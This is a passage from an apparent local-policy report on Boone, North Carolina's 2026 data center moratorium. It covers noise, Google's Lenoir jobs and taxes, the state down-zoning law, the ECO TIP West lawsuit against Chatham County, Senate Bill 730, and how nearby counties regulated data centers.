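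Noise also depends heavily on the equipment. Halving a fan's speed cuts its noise by about 15 decibels, so large, slow fans can move the same air much more quietly than the small, fast ones in a mining container. PrimeBlock's plan to put fewer servers in each container made sense because each container would need less cooling, so its fans could run more slowly.

Putting the machines in a building helps even more. Adams said the Marble mine was larger than the one on Harshaw Road but "wasn't near as loud" while it operated indoors. The comparison is informal and the mines had different neighbors, but it suggests that containers in a field posed a greater noise risk to Boone than computers in an old factory. An enclosed data center still has to get rid of its heat, so it usually has fans or chillers on the roof or beside the building. A low hum passes through walls more easily than a high whine.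 Common sound meters also give low pitches less weight, so a site can pass a decibel test and still bother people.

Generators are loud but run only during outages and tests. Core Scientific's plans for Marble included more than 170 diesel generators, WHQR reported. If the operator tested each one separately for half an hour a month, residents would hear more than 85 hours of testing a month. A 10-megawatt site in Boone might need about five generators, which would take two and a half hours to test on the same schedule. But after a storm like Hurricane Helene, they could run for days, and their exhaust would settle in the still valley air that also traps the noise.

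### Google's jobs and taxes in Lenoir

Mayor George told The Appalachian that the economic benefit is "overstated," and the best local test of that claim is Google's data center in Lenoir, in neighboring Caldwell County.

It has not created many jobs for an investment of more than $1 billion. An older company page, Google's *Lenoir, North Carolina*, gives a figure of more than 250. Mildenberg, in *Google mulls $600M Lenoir expansion, aided by tax breaks*, put employment at 400 in 2024. The exact number is a "trade secret" under Google's 2024 agreement with the city and county, according to Inside Climate News' *What Is the Economic Impact of Data Centers?*

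Even 400 jobs would be only 1.1% of employment in Caldwell County. The county's *Annual Report for the Year Ended June 30, 2025* does not include Google among the county's ten largest employers. The 400 figure could still be right, because the last two companies on the list had between 250 and 499 workers and Google could have ranked just below them. Some people at the site may also work for contractors.

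Google's share of the tax base was much larger than its roughly 1% share of jobs. Google and its subsidiary Tapaha Dynamics owned property assessed at $1.08 billion in fiscal 2025, or 12.2% of all taxable value in Caldwell County. The next largest taxpayer, the grocery distributor, had about a quarter as much.

At the county's rate of 63 cents per $100 of value, that property would owe $6.8 million a year before any rebates. Inside Climate News reported that Google paid about $5.2 million, nearly 10% of the county's property tax collections. The gap may come from rebates, a different tax year or the way the records list the subsidiary. Without Google, Caldwell would have to raise the tax on a $200,000 house by $130 to $175 a year to collect the same amount.

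Lenoir's experience shows that Andy Hill of MountainTrue was wrong to deny any direct local benefit, at least from a large data center. It also counts against MountainTrue's prediction that the buildings become outdated within 10 to 15 years. Google and Tapaha's assessed property was worth $755 million in fiscal 2015 and 43% more ten years later, before adjusting for inflation, when the site was about 18 years old. A less committed owner might not have kept investing, though.

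Data centers pay so much tax because North Carolina's local governments tax business equipment as well as land and buildings. A factory's machines need people to run them, while a small crew can look after a data center's thousands of expensive computers. But computers lose value quickly, so the tax falls unless the owner keeps replacing them, as Central Pines Regional Council warned. In a small example from Marble, Cherokee County received $268,000 from the site in 2024, and then revenue dropped sharply while the owner was converting it from cryptocurrency to AI.

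### Incentives and the 2026 expansion

Governments often give back part of the tax to attract the investment. In 2024, Lenoir and Caldwell County offered Google tax rebates of 50% on real estate and 85% on equipment for 20 years if it went ahead with an expansion of up to $600 million. Google might add up to 30 jobs and would contribute $6.8 million to ensure enough water.

The county taxes property inside Lenoir at 63 cents per $100 of value and the city adds 57 cents, for a total of $1.20. The tax on each $100 million of new equipment would therefore be $1.2 million in its first year, of which the two governments would keep $180,000 after the rebate. On $100 million of new buildings, they would keep $600,000.

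That was a good deal if Google would otherwise have expanded somewhere else, because the local governments gained money they would never have had. But Google might have built beside its existing campus anyway, in which case they gave up most of the tax unnecessarily. Outsiders can't really tell which it would have done, although a company that already has land, power and staff in one place has good reasons to stay.

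In March 2026 Google announced a much larger expansion, $1 billion over two years, according to North State Journal's *Google expands Lenoir data center with $1B investment* (2026). Caldwell County's *Google Announces New, Two-Year $1 Billion Investment in North Carolina* gives no number of new jobs, but it lists a $2 million energy fund, $270,000 for job training and $100,000 toward renovating a historic high school. These total about a quarter of one percent of the investment. The McDowell News reported that it was unclear whether Google would get further incentives.

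Some projects get no rebates. Catawba County, just south of Caldwell, expects Microsoft to pay property taxes on the full value of its sites there. The company's own projections are for 725 local jobs and $140 million in economic activity by 2028 (Microsoft, 2026).

The state has also subsidized the industry. Data centers pay no sales tax on much of their equipment if they meet wage and health insurance standards and their owners invest at least $75 million within five years. Inside Climate News reported that tax breaks for data centers cost state and local governments up to $57 million a year. Governor Josh Stein estimated that owners would save $450 million a year if developers built every proposed project, according to Smoky Mountain News. In the 2026 budget, lawmakers ended the exemption for data centers' electricity but kept the one for equipment.

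### What Boone might collect

Lenoir's results do not transfer well to Boone, because a data center that fit in Boone would be much smaller. Developers commonly spend $10 million or more per megawatt before buying any servers, so a 10-megawatt site could easily be worth $100 million. At an illustrative town rate of 40 cents per $100, Boone would collect $400,000 a year, or about $20 per resident. Watauga County would collect its own tax on the same property. If the site were just outside the town limits, Boone would collect no property tax from it, though residents might still hear its fans.

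A fair argument for a data center is that its tax revenue could matter more in Boone than in most towns, because Appalachian State University, the town's dominant institution, is a state body and pays no property tax on its campus.

A cryptocurrency mine would bring in less. The one at Marble had perhaps 10 to 15 employees when it was mining, by Adams's estimate, and the one on Harshaw Road had hardly any. As of January 2024, the Harshaw Road operator had not paid its property taxes for two years. Mayor James Reid of Andrews, a town near Marble, was still waiting for a soccer complex that the Marble company had promised.

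Visitor spending brings Watauga County $19.56 million in local taxes. If that revenue fell by 1.4%, the loss would equal what the Marble mine paid in 2024. No evidence suggests that one quiet building in a manufacturing district would drive visitors away, but a mine as loud as the one on Harshaw Road might if it were close to hotels or trails.

Overall, George was right about jobs. He was too dismissive of the tax revenue from data centers in general, though the gain from a project small enough to fit in Boone would be useful but not transformative.

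### The case against moratoriums

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Carolina Public Press that a moratorium signals an area is "closed for business," including for companies in other industries. Gary Salamido, who runs the North Carolina Chamber, told Carolina Journal that companies making long-term investments want predictable rules, and that a patchwork of local restrictions makes the whole state harder to invest in.

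The best version of this argument is that a town can lose projects without knowing it, because a company looking for a site can rule out every town with a moratorium without calling any of them. Boone had no known project in March 2026, but that doesn't fully answer the argument, since one could have appeared in the following year.

Two Republican legislators, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, argued that stopping a data center in North Carolina only moves it, along with its jobs and taxes, to a state such as Virginia or Georgia. They are probably right about large projects, since a local pause doesn't reduce demand for computing. But their argument is stronger against a statewide ban than against one small town's decision. If a data center were built in Boone, residents would bear the noise and the strain on their utility, while they would benefit from cloud computing wherever the servers were.

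Another critic, Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank that publishes Carolina Journal, doubted that moratoriums would have "much practical effect," because few places have the power, water and land for a data center. He would rather let large users build or buy their own electricity, so that they carry the financial risk. If he is right about places like Boone, the moratorium protected the town from very little, but critics also cannot easily argue that it drove away major investment.

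The claim about other industries is harder to test, and neither Diorio nor Salamido offered an example of a company that avoided a town because of a data center moratorium. Google announced its Lenoir expansion in the same month as Boone's vote, while moratoriums were spreading across the state, but it was enlarging an existing campus, so its decision is weak evidence of how newcomers would react.

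Boone could also answer Salamido on predictability. Under the old code, a company could not be sure how the town would apply noise standards meant for factories. Central Pines Regional Council advises communities to set clear expectations before a proposal arrives. Investors may find Boone easier to deal with than before if the pause ends in clear rules, but Salamido's criticism will be fair if the town council makes no progress on them or keeps extending the pause.

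Diorio also said that data centers delivered more than $1.3 billion in state and local taxes in 2024. That would average about $14 million for each of North Carolina's 93 or more data centers, nearly three times what Google paid in property tax on one of the largest. The total must include a lot besides property tax, perhaps taxes paid by suppliers and workers. The figure comes from an industry group, and the state cannot check it. The North Carolina Department of Commerce said it lacked the information to calculate the benefits, partly because operators do not have to report the tax exemptions they claim.

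Independent figures are scarce from opponents of data centers as well. MountainTrue was campaigning against data centers, and residents who hated the noise took most of the published sound readings in Cherokee County. Caldwell County's tax records are the most useful evidence because the county compiled them for ordinary financial reporting.

The moratorium was most likely to hurt small projects, which critics of moratoriums rarely mention. A 30,000-square-foot edge facility in an existing building could operate in Boone without making much noise or using much land. Its developer would have to wait until the pause ended or choose another town.

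## Lawsuits, the down-zoning law and the state bill: outside limits on the town, April to December 2026

Boone's council can write new rules for data centers, but state law and the courts determine which ones are valid. The strictest limit is the down-zoning law that Town Attorney Allison Meade raised in February. It makes a ban in M-1, the most obvious replacement for the moratorium, almost impossible to adopt.

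### The down-zoning law of December 2024

Until late 2024, a North Carolina town could remove a permitted use from a zoning district even if the landowners objected. The owners had to consent only when someone other than the town, such as a neighbor, had asked for the change. The General Assembly took that power away from Boone and other towns in a Hurricane Helene relief bill, which became law over Governor Roy Cooper's veto on December 11, 2024.

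A local government now may not initiate, enact or enforce a down-zoning without the written consent of every owner whose property it affects. ECO TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), which a land developer filed against Chatham County in April, quotes the definition. A zoning change is a down-zoning if it does any one of these things:

- lowers the density of development allowed on the land;
- cuts the permitted uses "specified in a zoning ordinance" to fewer than before;
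- creates any kind of nonconformity on land outside a residential district.

A nonconformity is an existing use, lot, building or site feature that no longer meets the rules. The legislature does not appear to have changed the definition since 2024.

Removing data centers from M-1 would fall under the second part, so Boone would need a signature from everyone who owns M-1 land. Even owners with no interest in data centers have little reason to sign, since giving up a permitted use can only reduce what a buyer might pay.

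The town could still argue that it would not be removing a protected use, because the law protects uses "specified" in the code and Boone's code allowed data centers only as a form of manufacturing. That argument would be risky, because Meade had told the council in a public meeting that the manufacturing category covered data centers, and courts tend to side with the landowner when zoning rules are unclear. Losing could also be expensive, since state law requires a court to award legal fees to the winner when a local government has violated a clear limit on its authority.

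### Prohibitions, and standards that work like one

Mayor Dalton George said after the vote that Boone would pursue "prohibitions" as well as regulations. Meade's advice would still allow some prohibitions. The town could state that data centers are forbidden in districts that never allowed them, since no landowner there would lose a permitted use. It could probably also forbid evaporative cooling, or mining machines in open-air containers, because those rules would restrict how a site operates but leave the use itself legal. Given what happened near Murphy, a rule against open-air containers might help neighbors more than any other option. But a landowner could argue that a containerized mine is a separate use that M-1 used to allow, so even this rule carries some legal risk.

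The town might instead keep data centers in M-1 but require a special use permit, so that a board would hear evidence before each decision. ECO TIP argues that removing a use's by-right status down-zones it. But the statute refers to "permitted uses" without mentioning by-right approval, and a use that needs a special permit is arguably still permitted. Boone would be safer if it kept data centers as a by-right use and set standards an engineer can measure.

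Standards can also be so strict that nobody can meet them. A square ten-acre lot is 660 feet on each side. A 100-foot setback from every boundary leaves almost five acres to build on, a 200-foot setback leaves about an acre and a half, and a 330-foot setback leaves nothing. Boone has few level lots even that large, so a setback that seems moderate in a flat rural county could exclude data centers from the whole district. An owner could challenge such a setback as a cut in both density and permitted uses.

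The statute has no test for when a standard becomes a ban. A sensible test would be whether a developer could comply on a real M-1 lot using equipment that is available to buy. A noise limit would pass if an enclosed building with large, slow fans could meet it, but not if it were below the valley's ordinary nighttime sound level. Planners would have to check their standards against real lots before they could defend them.

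The rule on nonconformities needs less attention, but a careless draft could still violate it. If someone already runs a small data center in M-1, new setback or noise rules could make it nonconforming, and the town would need the owner's consent. The town can avoid this by applying its standards only to new sites.

### ECO TIP West v. Chatham County

Chatham County, west of Raleigh, adopted a twelve-month moratorium on February 11, 2026. ECO TIP West, which owns an industrial park of more than 400 acres, sued on April 23. It wanted to develop a data center of about 750 megawatts in the park, including cryptocurrency mining. That capacity is about 30 times the estimated average load of New River Light and Power, Boone's main utility.

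This account comes from ECO TIP West's own filing, so the county might dispute parts of it. Chatham's zoning allowed "data processing, hosting and related services" by right on heavy industrial land with public water and sewer. In October 2025, Duke Energy required proof of zoning to keep the project's place in line for electricity. On October 29, ECO TIP West's lawyer told the county attorney that the company needed a letter by 5:30 that afternoon, and the county issued a written determination the same day. On October 30, after the water utility confirmed that it could serve the site, the planning director wrote that the use was allowed by right.

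Less than three months later, on January 20, the commissioners added a moratorium to their agenda at the start of a regular meeting. The county manager told them it would not affect any active application or project. ECO TIP submitted a site plan at 3:09 p.m. on the day of the hearing. Twelve people spoke for the moratorium that evening and four against it, and the commissioners adopted it unanimously. The county then stopped reviewing the site plan. On March 17 the county attorney wrote that the planning department had decided the project was not exempt, but gave no reason.

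The lawsuit challenges both the ordinance and the county's refusal to exempt the project. The company's best procedural argument is that the county didn't list the alternatives it had considered, as state law required. The ordinance said only that the county had looked for some and "found none." The company also argues that a year was too long because the county could change its zoning text in under 90 days. That may be enough time for the notices and hearings, but it leaves the county little time to study the subject first.

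Another of its procedural arguments is much weaker. ECO TIP claims that the county mistakenly imposed a moratorium on the "approval of new zoning regulation," when the law only lets counties pause development approvals. But ECO TIP later quotes the full sentence in its complaint, under which the moratorium expires after a year "or on approval of new zoning regulation[s]." The phrase describes when the moratorium ends, and another section of the ordinance applies the moratorium to "all development approvals."

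ECO TIP's down-zoning claim relies on the word "initiate." The company argues that the moratorium initiated an illegal down-zoning because the county had said it planned to end by-right approval for data centers. This reading seems strained, since state law explicitly lets local governments pause approvals while they write new rules. If a pause before stricter rules counted as a down-zoning, local governments could hardly ever use that power on industrial land. The argument would be stronger against the final rules than against the pause.

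ECO TIP also argues that Chatham cannot justify a pause by pointing to water and electricity, because it has no authority to regulate either. Duke and the state Utilities Commission control the power, and a separate utility supplies the water. The company cites a 1995 federal ruling that it says stopped Wake County from blocking a permitted use by controlling its access to water.

### Vested rights in practice

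The most important issue in the case is whether ECO TIP has vested rights. The company says the October determination gave it a protected right immediately, before it spent any more money. State law protects uses that have a development permit, which it defines as a written approval required before work starts. The company calls the October document a zoning permit. The county gave it a permit number but titled it a "Zoning Interpretation." If it was only an interpretation of the zoning rules, it may not count as an approval.

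ECO TIP also claims an exemption for development where the owner has spent substantial money in good-faith reliance on an earlier approval. It attached invoices for $11,313,768 and listed 21 county, city and state approvals from 2022 and 2023. The approvals cover demolition, grading, stormwater, water and sewer lines, a driveway and a wall. Almost any large factory would need the same work. Duke did not finish its study of the data center's power needs until January 2025.

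A court has to decide whether money spent preparing the land for industry in general counts as money spent on this data center. If it does, the owner of almost any improved industrial site could claim an exemption from almost any moratorium on an industrial use. If it doesn't, a developer who prepares a site before choosing the exact use could lose millions when the rules change. The company has a more sympathetic case than a speculator who only bought a field, because the county had confirmed the use in writing.

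The site plan gave ECO TIP another argument, based on permit choice, a developer's right to keep the rules that were in force when it applied. The moratorium statute applies that right "when permit processing resumes," which suggests that the developer must wait for the pause to end. ECO TIP argues that it can choose immediately. But it concedes in its complaint that the county's zoning ordinance did not require the review it had submitted the plan for, so the county could answer that the plan was not a permit application.

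Chatham County had not filed a formal response when North State Journal covered the lawsuit, about a week after the filing. The county's *Data Center Moratorium* attributes the pause to the effects of large data centers on infrastructure, water, energy, noise and pollution, and to the need to study standards before permitting any projects. Those reasons support a moratorium, but they do not address the claim that this project was exempt.

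### The ruling and the disputes that followed

A state judge ruled for the developer by September 19, 2026. Law360's headline, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*, describes an exemption, while the article's summary says the judge "rejected" the moratorium. An exemption would let one project proceed and leave the moratorium in force for everyone else, which would fit the unusual facts of the case. If the judge instead found the ordinance itself invalid, the ruling would be a warning to any government with similarly thin findings, including Boone.

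A trial judge's decision does not bind judges in other cases, so the ruling had no direct legal effect on Boone's moratorium. Only a higher court could set a precedent for the whole state.

Local officials were still wary of lawsuits. Around the end of September, a proposed moratorium in Forsyth County failed after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). But Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a challenge partly because the developer had been inconsistent about the property interest it claimed. The judge left the developer free to sue again.

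Approving a data center can also lead to a lawsuit. In November, environmental advocates filed another lawsuit over the huge project in Stokes County, alleging that commissioners had rezoned the land without thoroughly reviewing research (Laissle, 2026, *Stokes County faces new lawsuit over massive data center project*). A by-right approval in Boone would give opponents less to challenge in court, because staff would only check whether the project met the written standards, without a council vote.

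### How the same arguments would fare against Boone

No developer in Boone is known to have a permit, an application or substantial project expenses, so the claims that probably helped ECO TIP most don't apply. But an owner of M-1 land could still challenge the ordinance itself, for example if a buyer backed out because of the moratorium.

| Argument from the Chatham case | Use against Boone |
|---|---|
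| The ordinance lacks the required statements | Possible, though Boone named one rejected alternative and Chatham named none |
| Twelve months is too long | Possible, but Boone's ordinance has a month-by-month schedule |
| The pause begins an illegal down-zoning | Weak, because Boone promised standards and did not mention removing the use |
| Local government cannot regulate water or power | Partly available, because Boone runs its own water system but not the electric utilities |
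| The owner has vested rights or an exemption | Fails without an earlier approval |
| The owner may choose the old rules | Fails without an application from before the moratorium |

If courts accept ECO TIP's broad view of spending, an M-1 owner who had recently graded a lot under a town permit might revive the exemption argument by saying the work was for a data center. The owner would need some evidence, and there is no such plan in Boone's records from February and March. Meade's general advice to the council would not help, since it was not a written approval for anyone's land.

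The argument about utilities affects the permanent rules more than the moratorium. The town does not regulate either local electric utility, so a cap on a building's megawatts would invite the objection that Boone was regulating electricity. Asking a developer for a letter confirming that the utility can serve the site would be easier to defend, because the utility would still make the decision. The town has more control over its own water system, but the 1995 ruling that ECO TIP cites suggests that it could not refuse water just to keep out a use its zoning allows.

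Public remarks could also be used against the town in a lawsuit. ECO TIP quoted the chair of Chatham's commissioners as evidence of what the county intended. Someone suing over Boone's final rules would probably quote George on "prohibitions," especially if the setbacks or noise limits were impossible to meet.

The Chatham ruling came a little under five months after the lawsuit was filed, even though courts must give these cases priority. At that pace, a court would not rule on a lawsuit filed against Boone in December 2026 until after the moratorium expired on March 22, 2027. The permanent rules will have no expiration date, so they are a more likely target for a lawsuit than the moratorium.

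### What Senate Bill 730 would require

Senate Bill 730 is the main attempt at statewide rules. In *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill*, Wagner (2026) described it in June as North Carolina's most sweeping effort so far to regulate data center development. The House passed its version, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), on June 3.

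Nearly all of the bill's data center rules apply only to facilities with a peak monthly demand of at least 100 megawatts. The definition also excludes computer equipment that only supports another kind of business, such as a hospital's server room. The bill does not mention cryptocurrency. A large mine would probably qualify as a place that processes digital data, but an operator could dispute that.

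**Site assessment and noise.** The bill would require a developer to study how the site would sound at homes and schools within 500 feet of its boundary before a local government approved a rezoning, special use permit or building permit. The local government could also ask for studies of water, air quality, plumes of warm air, farmland, parks, historic sites and forest. The bill sets no decibel limit. Officials would compare the results with their own noise ordinance and comprehensive plan, so a county with neither would have no way to act on the study. The 500-foot distance also looks short for the mountains, since a resident near Murphy reported noise from a cryptocurrency mine almost eight times as far away.

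The developer would have to attest that the site will use closed-loop or liquid cooling that minimizes water use. State environmental regulators would also write water standards that do not allow evaporation as "a primary method of heat rejection." This wording is better than a closed-loop requirement alone, because a closed loop can still release its heat through an evaporative tower. The word "primary" would still allow some evaporation on hot days.

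S 730 would require a large data center to have a contract with its electric utility that includes minimum bills, credit protections and terms for leaving early. The contract would have to last long enough for the utility to recover its added costs. An earlier draft set a minimum of 15 years, according to UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 730* (2026). The bill calls for terms "designed to" protect other customers and aims to prevent subsidies as far as "reasonably feasible." This is a little softer than the description in Bae (2026), *NC bill would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades*, which said that developers would have to cover the cost of grid expansion and new power plants. The rule covers electric public utilities, which generally do not include cooperatives in North Carolina, so it would probably not apply to Blue Ridge Energy.

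The state bill would bar local governments from offering economic incentives for new data centers above the threshold, but existing agreements would stand. A deal like Google's 2024 rebates in Lenoir would be illegal for a new 100-megawatt campus. Nobody could use eminent domain, the power to take private land for a public purpose, to get a site for a data center of any size. The bill would also bar governments and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from acquiring large data centers or the land under them.

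Under the bill, an approved site could expand without a new assessment if the addition used less than 100 megawatts. A developer could therefore open with 90 megawatts, add 90 later, and end up well above the threshold without ever doing the noise study.

Almost none of this would apply to a project that could fit in Boone. For a ten-megawatt site or a few containers of mining machines, the town's own standards would still be the only specific ones. But Boone could borrow the bill's noise study and cooling rule and apply them at a much lower threshold, perhaps with a wider study area.

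Neither the House text nor the changes that the UNC School of Government listed for the June 2 version restrict local moratoriums. The section on site assessments states that it does not limit "existing local zoning authority." That would protect Boone's current powers, but it would not restore the power to ban data centers in M-1, because the down-zoning law had already removed it. The section on water standards has no similar statement, so a developer might argue that the state had taken over that subject, at least for the largest sites.

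### A stalled bill and calls for a statewide pause

The Senate first passed the bill in 2025, voting 29–18 on second reading, according to NC Political News' *Ratepayer Protection Act would add rules for data centers*. The House then rewrote it. The Sierra Club's *Letter from Jones Street* (2026) credits negotiations between House Speaker Destin Hall and two Democrats, Pricey Harrison and Maria Cervania, with the water standards and a clearer definition of data centers.

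Most Democrats voted against the bill anyway because of its energy provisions. It would bar regulators from letting utilities retire coal plants and other large, dependable power plants until the state had approved at least 1,000 megawatts of new nuclear capacity at one facility. The House passed it 69–44. E&E News' *Stringent data center bill clears North Carolina state House* reported that only two Democrats joined the Republicans, although several others had spoken in favor of the data center rules. Keeping coal plants open longer could also work against the climate goals that Boone used to justify its moratorium.

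The bill went back to the Senate, which had to accept the House's changes or negotiate. It was in the Senate's rules committee at the end of June, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear powered-data center legislation advances in N.C. House* (2026), and it does not appear to have become law by early December. Some of its deadlines have already passed, including the September 1, 2026, deadline for regulators to finish the water rules. If the Senate does not act before the newly elected legislature convenes in January 2027, the bill will die.

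On July 23 Duke Energy joined a voluntary federal pledge that households and small businesses will not pay the growing electricity costs of data centers. *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson asked the company to make the pledge enforceable. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that a federal bill to press state regulators to reduce costs linked to data centers stalled in the US Senate. That bill is separate from North Carolina's, despite the similar name.

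Others want a temporary statewide halt to construction. Representative Donnie Loftis, a Republican from Gaston County, proposed a two-year moratorium. On October 28, Chatham County leaders and environmental activists also asked Stein for a statewide halt. According to *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Taylor, 2026), organizers called Chatham the sixth county to make that request, after Vance, Forsyth, Richmond, Durham and Buncombe. Forsyth's own proposed moratorium had failed over legal concerns a few weeks before Chatham's request.

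A statewide halt would appeal to local governments because the state would carry most of the legal risk. Stein would probably need the legislature's help, but the legislature's main bill would regulate large data centers without pausing them. A state moratorium could keep developers out of Boone after March 22, 2027, but unless lawmakers also changed the down-zoning law, the town would still need every M-1 owner's consent to ban data centers permanently on M-1 land.

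## Watauga County's response and Boone's permanent rules, April to December 2026

Boone's moratorium applies only within the town limits, so Watauga County's rules determine whether a developer could build a data center just outside them.

### How Boone lost control of the land around it

Boone used to zone a ring of land outside its limits. A common complaint about such zoning is that residents live under a town's rules but cannot vote in its elections. In 2016, the state Supreme Court upheld a law that ended this power for Boone. After that, the main local control on heavy development in the area was the county's High Impact Land Use Ordinance, which applies special rules to listed heavy uses, such as asphalt plants, without dividing the whole county into zoning districts.

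The county responded to the ruling much as Boone later responded to data centers. According to Wood's *Commissioners Unanimously Approve HILU Recommendations Before Moratorium Expires*, commissioners halted high-impact development in the former ring while the planning board reviewed the ordinance, then unanimously adopted changes a few days before the halt ended on March 10, 2017. They added motor sports facilities to the list of high-impact uses, increased some setbacks and made permits expire after two years without reasonable progress. The county finished within about three months of the ruling, but it was revising existing rules for uses it mostly understood.

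Under Watauga County's 2017 rules, the Board of Adjustment heard evidence on each application for a high-impact permit, and the county notified neighbors by mail 25 days before the hearing. Boone required no such hearing for a data center in its M-1 district before the moratorium. If the county still uses its 2017 procedure and adds data centers to its list of high-impact uses, a project outside town would get more public scrutiny than one in town would have gotten then.

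The county may also have more legal freedom than the town. The down-zoning law protects uses "specified in a zoning ordinance," and most of Watauga County has no zoning, so there is no list of permitted uses to cut. Clay County's outright ban suggests that at least one mountain county believes it has this freedom, although a court could disagree.

### The county hearing of April 21

On March 23, the day of Boone's vote, the county commissioners voted unanimously to schedule a hearing on data centers, Watauga Online reported. Planning Director Jason Walker proposed a one-year moratorium. According to *North Carolina Moratoria*, Walker said the county lacked the power capacity for such sites and that large ones use 1.5 million gallons of water a day. That is a third of what Boone's treatment plant can handle. Even a site that removed all its heat by evaporation would need about 160 megawatts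 of equipment to lose that much water, so the figure is a poor guide to a small data center's water use.

Staff told commissioners before the hearing that the High Impact Land Use Ordinance did not define or regulate data centers. The board could direct staff to prepare a moratorium, ask the planning board for recommendations or schedule work sessions, Watauga Online reported. If the board chose a moratorium, staff planned to write permanent rules with help from utilities, state environmental agencies and the UNC School of Government. That plan was stronger than the one in Boone's ordinance, which named no outside experts.

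MountainTrue campaigned for the county measure with the same arguments it had used in Boone. This time its online form accepted messages only from Watauga County residents, so the responses reflected local opinion somewhat better than those to its earlier appeal to the whole High Country.

It is unclear what the commissioners decided. *North Carolina Moratoria* listed the measure as pending on April 30 and could not confirm that the board had adopted it. Its entry also mentions an instruction to staff to write regulations "within the moratorium year," but this may describe Walker's proposal rather than a vote. On April 10, Blue Ridge Public Radio had included Watauga among the counties with moratoriums, but that was 11 days before the hearing, and the station had probably confused the county with Boone.

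The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that the county did nothing. At the end of April, its online archive of agendas and minutes had no records from 2026, so a vote could easily have gone unnoticed outside the county.

If commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium on April 21, it would expire about a month after Boone's. If they did not, and have not since changed the High Impact Land Use Ordinance, a data center outside Boone would face mainly the general rules for any large construction project. These rules cover erosion, flooding and drinking-water watersheds, but would do almost nothing about noise or electricity use. The board considered amendments to all three sets of rules at the same April meeting.

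Boone should account for that uncertainty when it writes its own rules, because strict standards in M-1 might only move a small project across the town line if the county has none. Boone would then hear the noise but collect no property tax from the project. The town and county could prevent this by adopting the same noise and cooling limits.

### Boone's rule-writing since March

Early December 2026 falls in month nine of the schedule in the Town of Boone ordinance, when the town should have a draft text amendment and be holding at least one public workshop on it.

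No published study, draft, workshop notice or Planning Commission item showing the town's progress has turned up. Work may still be under way, since staff can research and write for months without publishing anything, and a routine planning workshop may attract no press coverage.

Boone may have to hold the final public hearing about a month before the March 22 deadline. Under the town's schedule, the Planning Commission comments after the hearing, and state law lets a council act without those comments only once the commission has had the draft for 30 days. If the town sent the draft over at the hearing and the commission took all 30 days, the hearing would have to happen by about February 19, and the first newspaper notice would have to appear in early February. In practice, staff need a nearly finished draft by the end of January.

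Other governments have found it slow to draft rules. McDowell County, east of Asheville, had a six-month moratorium, and its planning board was still working on rules in mid-November, according to Conley (2026), in *McDowell commissioners hear concerns about data centers, get update on proposed rules*. Charlotte had a task force, six community engagement sessions and a report on data center impacts from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group. The report made no direct recommendations for changing the city's rules. On October 26, the city extended its moratorium to no later than October 18, 2027, and it plans to hire a consultant to help write the requirements.

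Boone can draw on other counties' work. Gates County's moratorium, which has nearly the same schedule as Boone's, was due to end around December 16, so its permanent rules could be available before Boone's hearing. Jones said in August that Durham County expected a draft of a regional model ordinance by December and planned to begin its own adoption process in January. Surry County's attorney suggested that the county's steering committee visit a data center and talk to power providers and environmental officials, WFAE reported. Boone's planners could also visit one in Lenoir, in the next county.

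### Restrictions without a moratorium

Macon County, in the mountains southwest of Asheville, went straight to permanent restrictions on August 11. Its commissioners unanimously amended a high-impact ordinance to limit data centers and cryptocurrency mines to operating from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., while other high-impact businesses may operate from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. They also required a 750-foot setback and banned operations in cargo containers, truck trailers or railroad cars, according to *Macon County moves to restrict data centers* (Perrotti, 2026).

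The limit on operating hours alone would make most data centers impractical. A cryptocurrency mine would lose 15 hours of income a day, and a data center that served a hospital could not shut down at 5 p.m. The setback would also exclude most land. If it applied along every property line, a square lot would need almost 52 acres before it had room for any building.

County Attorney Eric Ridenour defended this approach, telling commissioners they would be in a stronger legal position "if you regulate it to the point that it's not going to happen." Ridenour doubted that any moratorium in the region would survive in court, arguing that a government has to show that the alternatives would not work and that promising to study a problem does not fix it.

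Boone's ordinance is also weak on alternatives, but the objection to study is weaker there because Boone's schedule leads to a vote on new standards. Ridenour also seems too confident that extreme rules are legally safe. In M-1, a requirement to shut down every night would look very much like a ban, and a developer could quote the attorney's explanation of what such rules are for. Macon's approach suits Watauga County's ordinance better than Boone's zoning code.

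Commissioners in Davidson County, south of Winston-Salem, were divided over a proposed moratorium in late September (Ford, 2026, *Davidson commissioners remain divided on data centers, but will revisit potential moratorium*). A month later, after hours of debate and a heated public comment period, they rejected a moratorium and tightened the county's data center rules (Laissle, 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*). Officials in Sanford and surrounding Lee County also updated their rules without a moratorium, and warned in a public notice that one would create a "legal quagmire," WFAE reported.

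A week after Macon's vote, neighboring Jackson County did the opposite and adopted a one-year moratorium. It runs to August 18, 2027, and covers rezonings and demolition permits as well as building permits. Acting before the first data center opens makes sense because, as Planning Director Michael Poston said, new rules can raise questions about down-zoning and nonconformities once one arrives (Perri, 2026, *Jackson implements data center moratorium*).

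Forsyth County's late start on regulating data centers left it in an awkward position. Staff found that the code already allowed data centers by right in many nonresidential districts and that the down-zoning law restricted what the county could change, according to *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question* (Montgomery, 2026). Boone has the same problem in M-1, but apparently no developer is waiting to build there.

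### Rules Boone could borrow

Randolph County, south of Greensboro, adopted one of the most detailed sets of rules in August, although nobody had applied to build a data center there. More than 30 people spoke at the hearing, and at least a dozen of them wanted a moratorium. County Attorney Ben Morgan told them that a court would probably overturn an ordinance that simply said "no data centers," according to Randolph Hub's *Randolph County Commissioners Adopt Data Center Restrictions After Packed, Hours-Long Public Hearing* (2026).

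Edgecombe County, in eastern North Carolina, wanted data centers and wrote its rules with developers involved. The best available account is Citizen Portal's *Edgecombe County OKs UDO change to allow data centers* (2025), a summary that AI software wrote from the meeting video, so Boone would need to check the wording against the county's code before copying any of the rules.

| Subject | Randolph County | Edgecombe County |
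|---|---|---|
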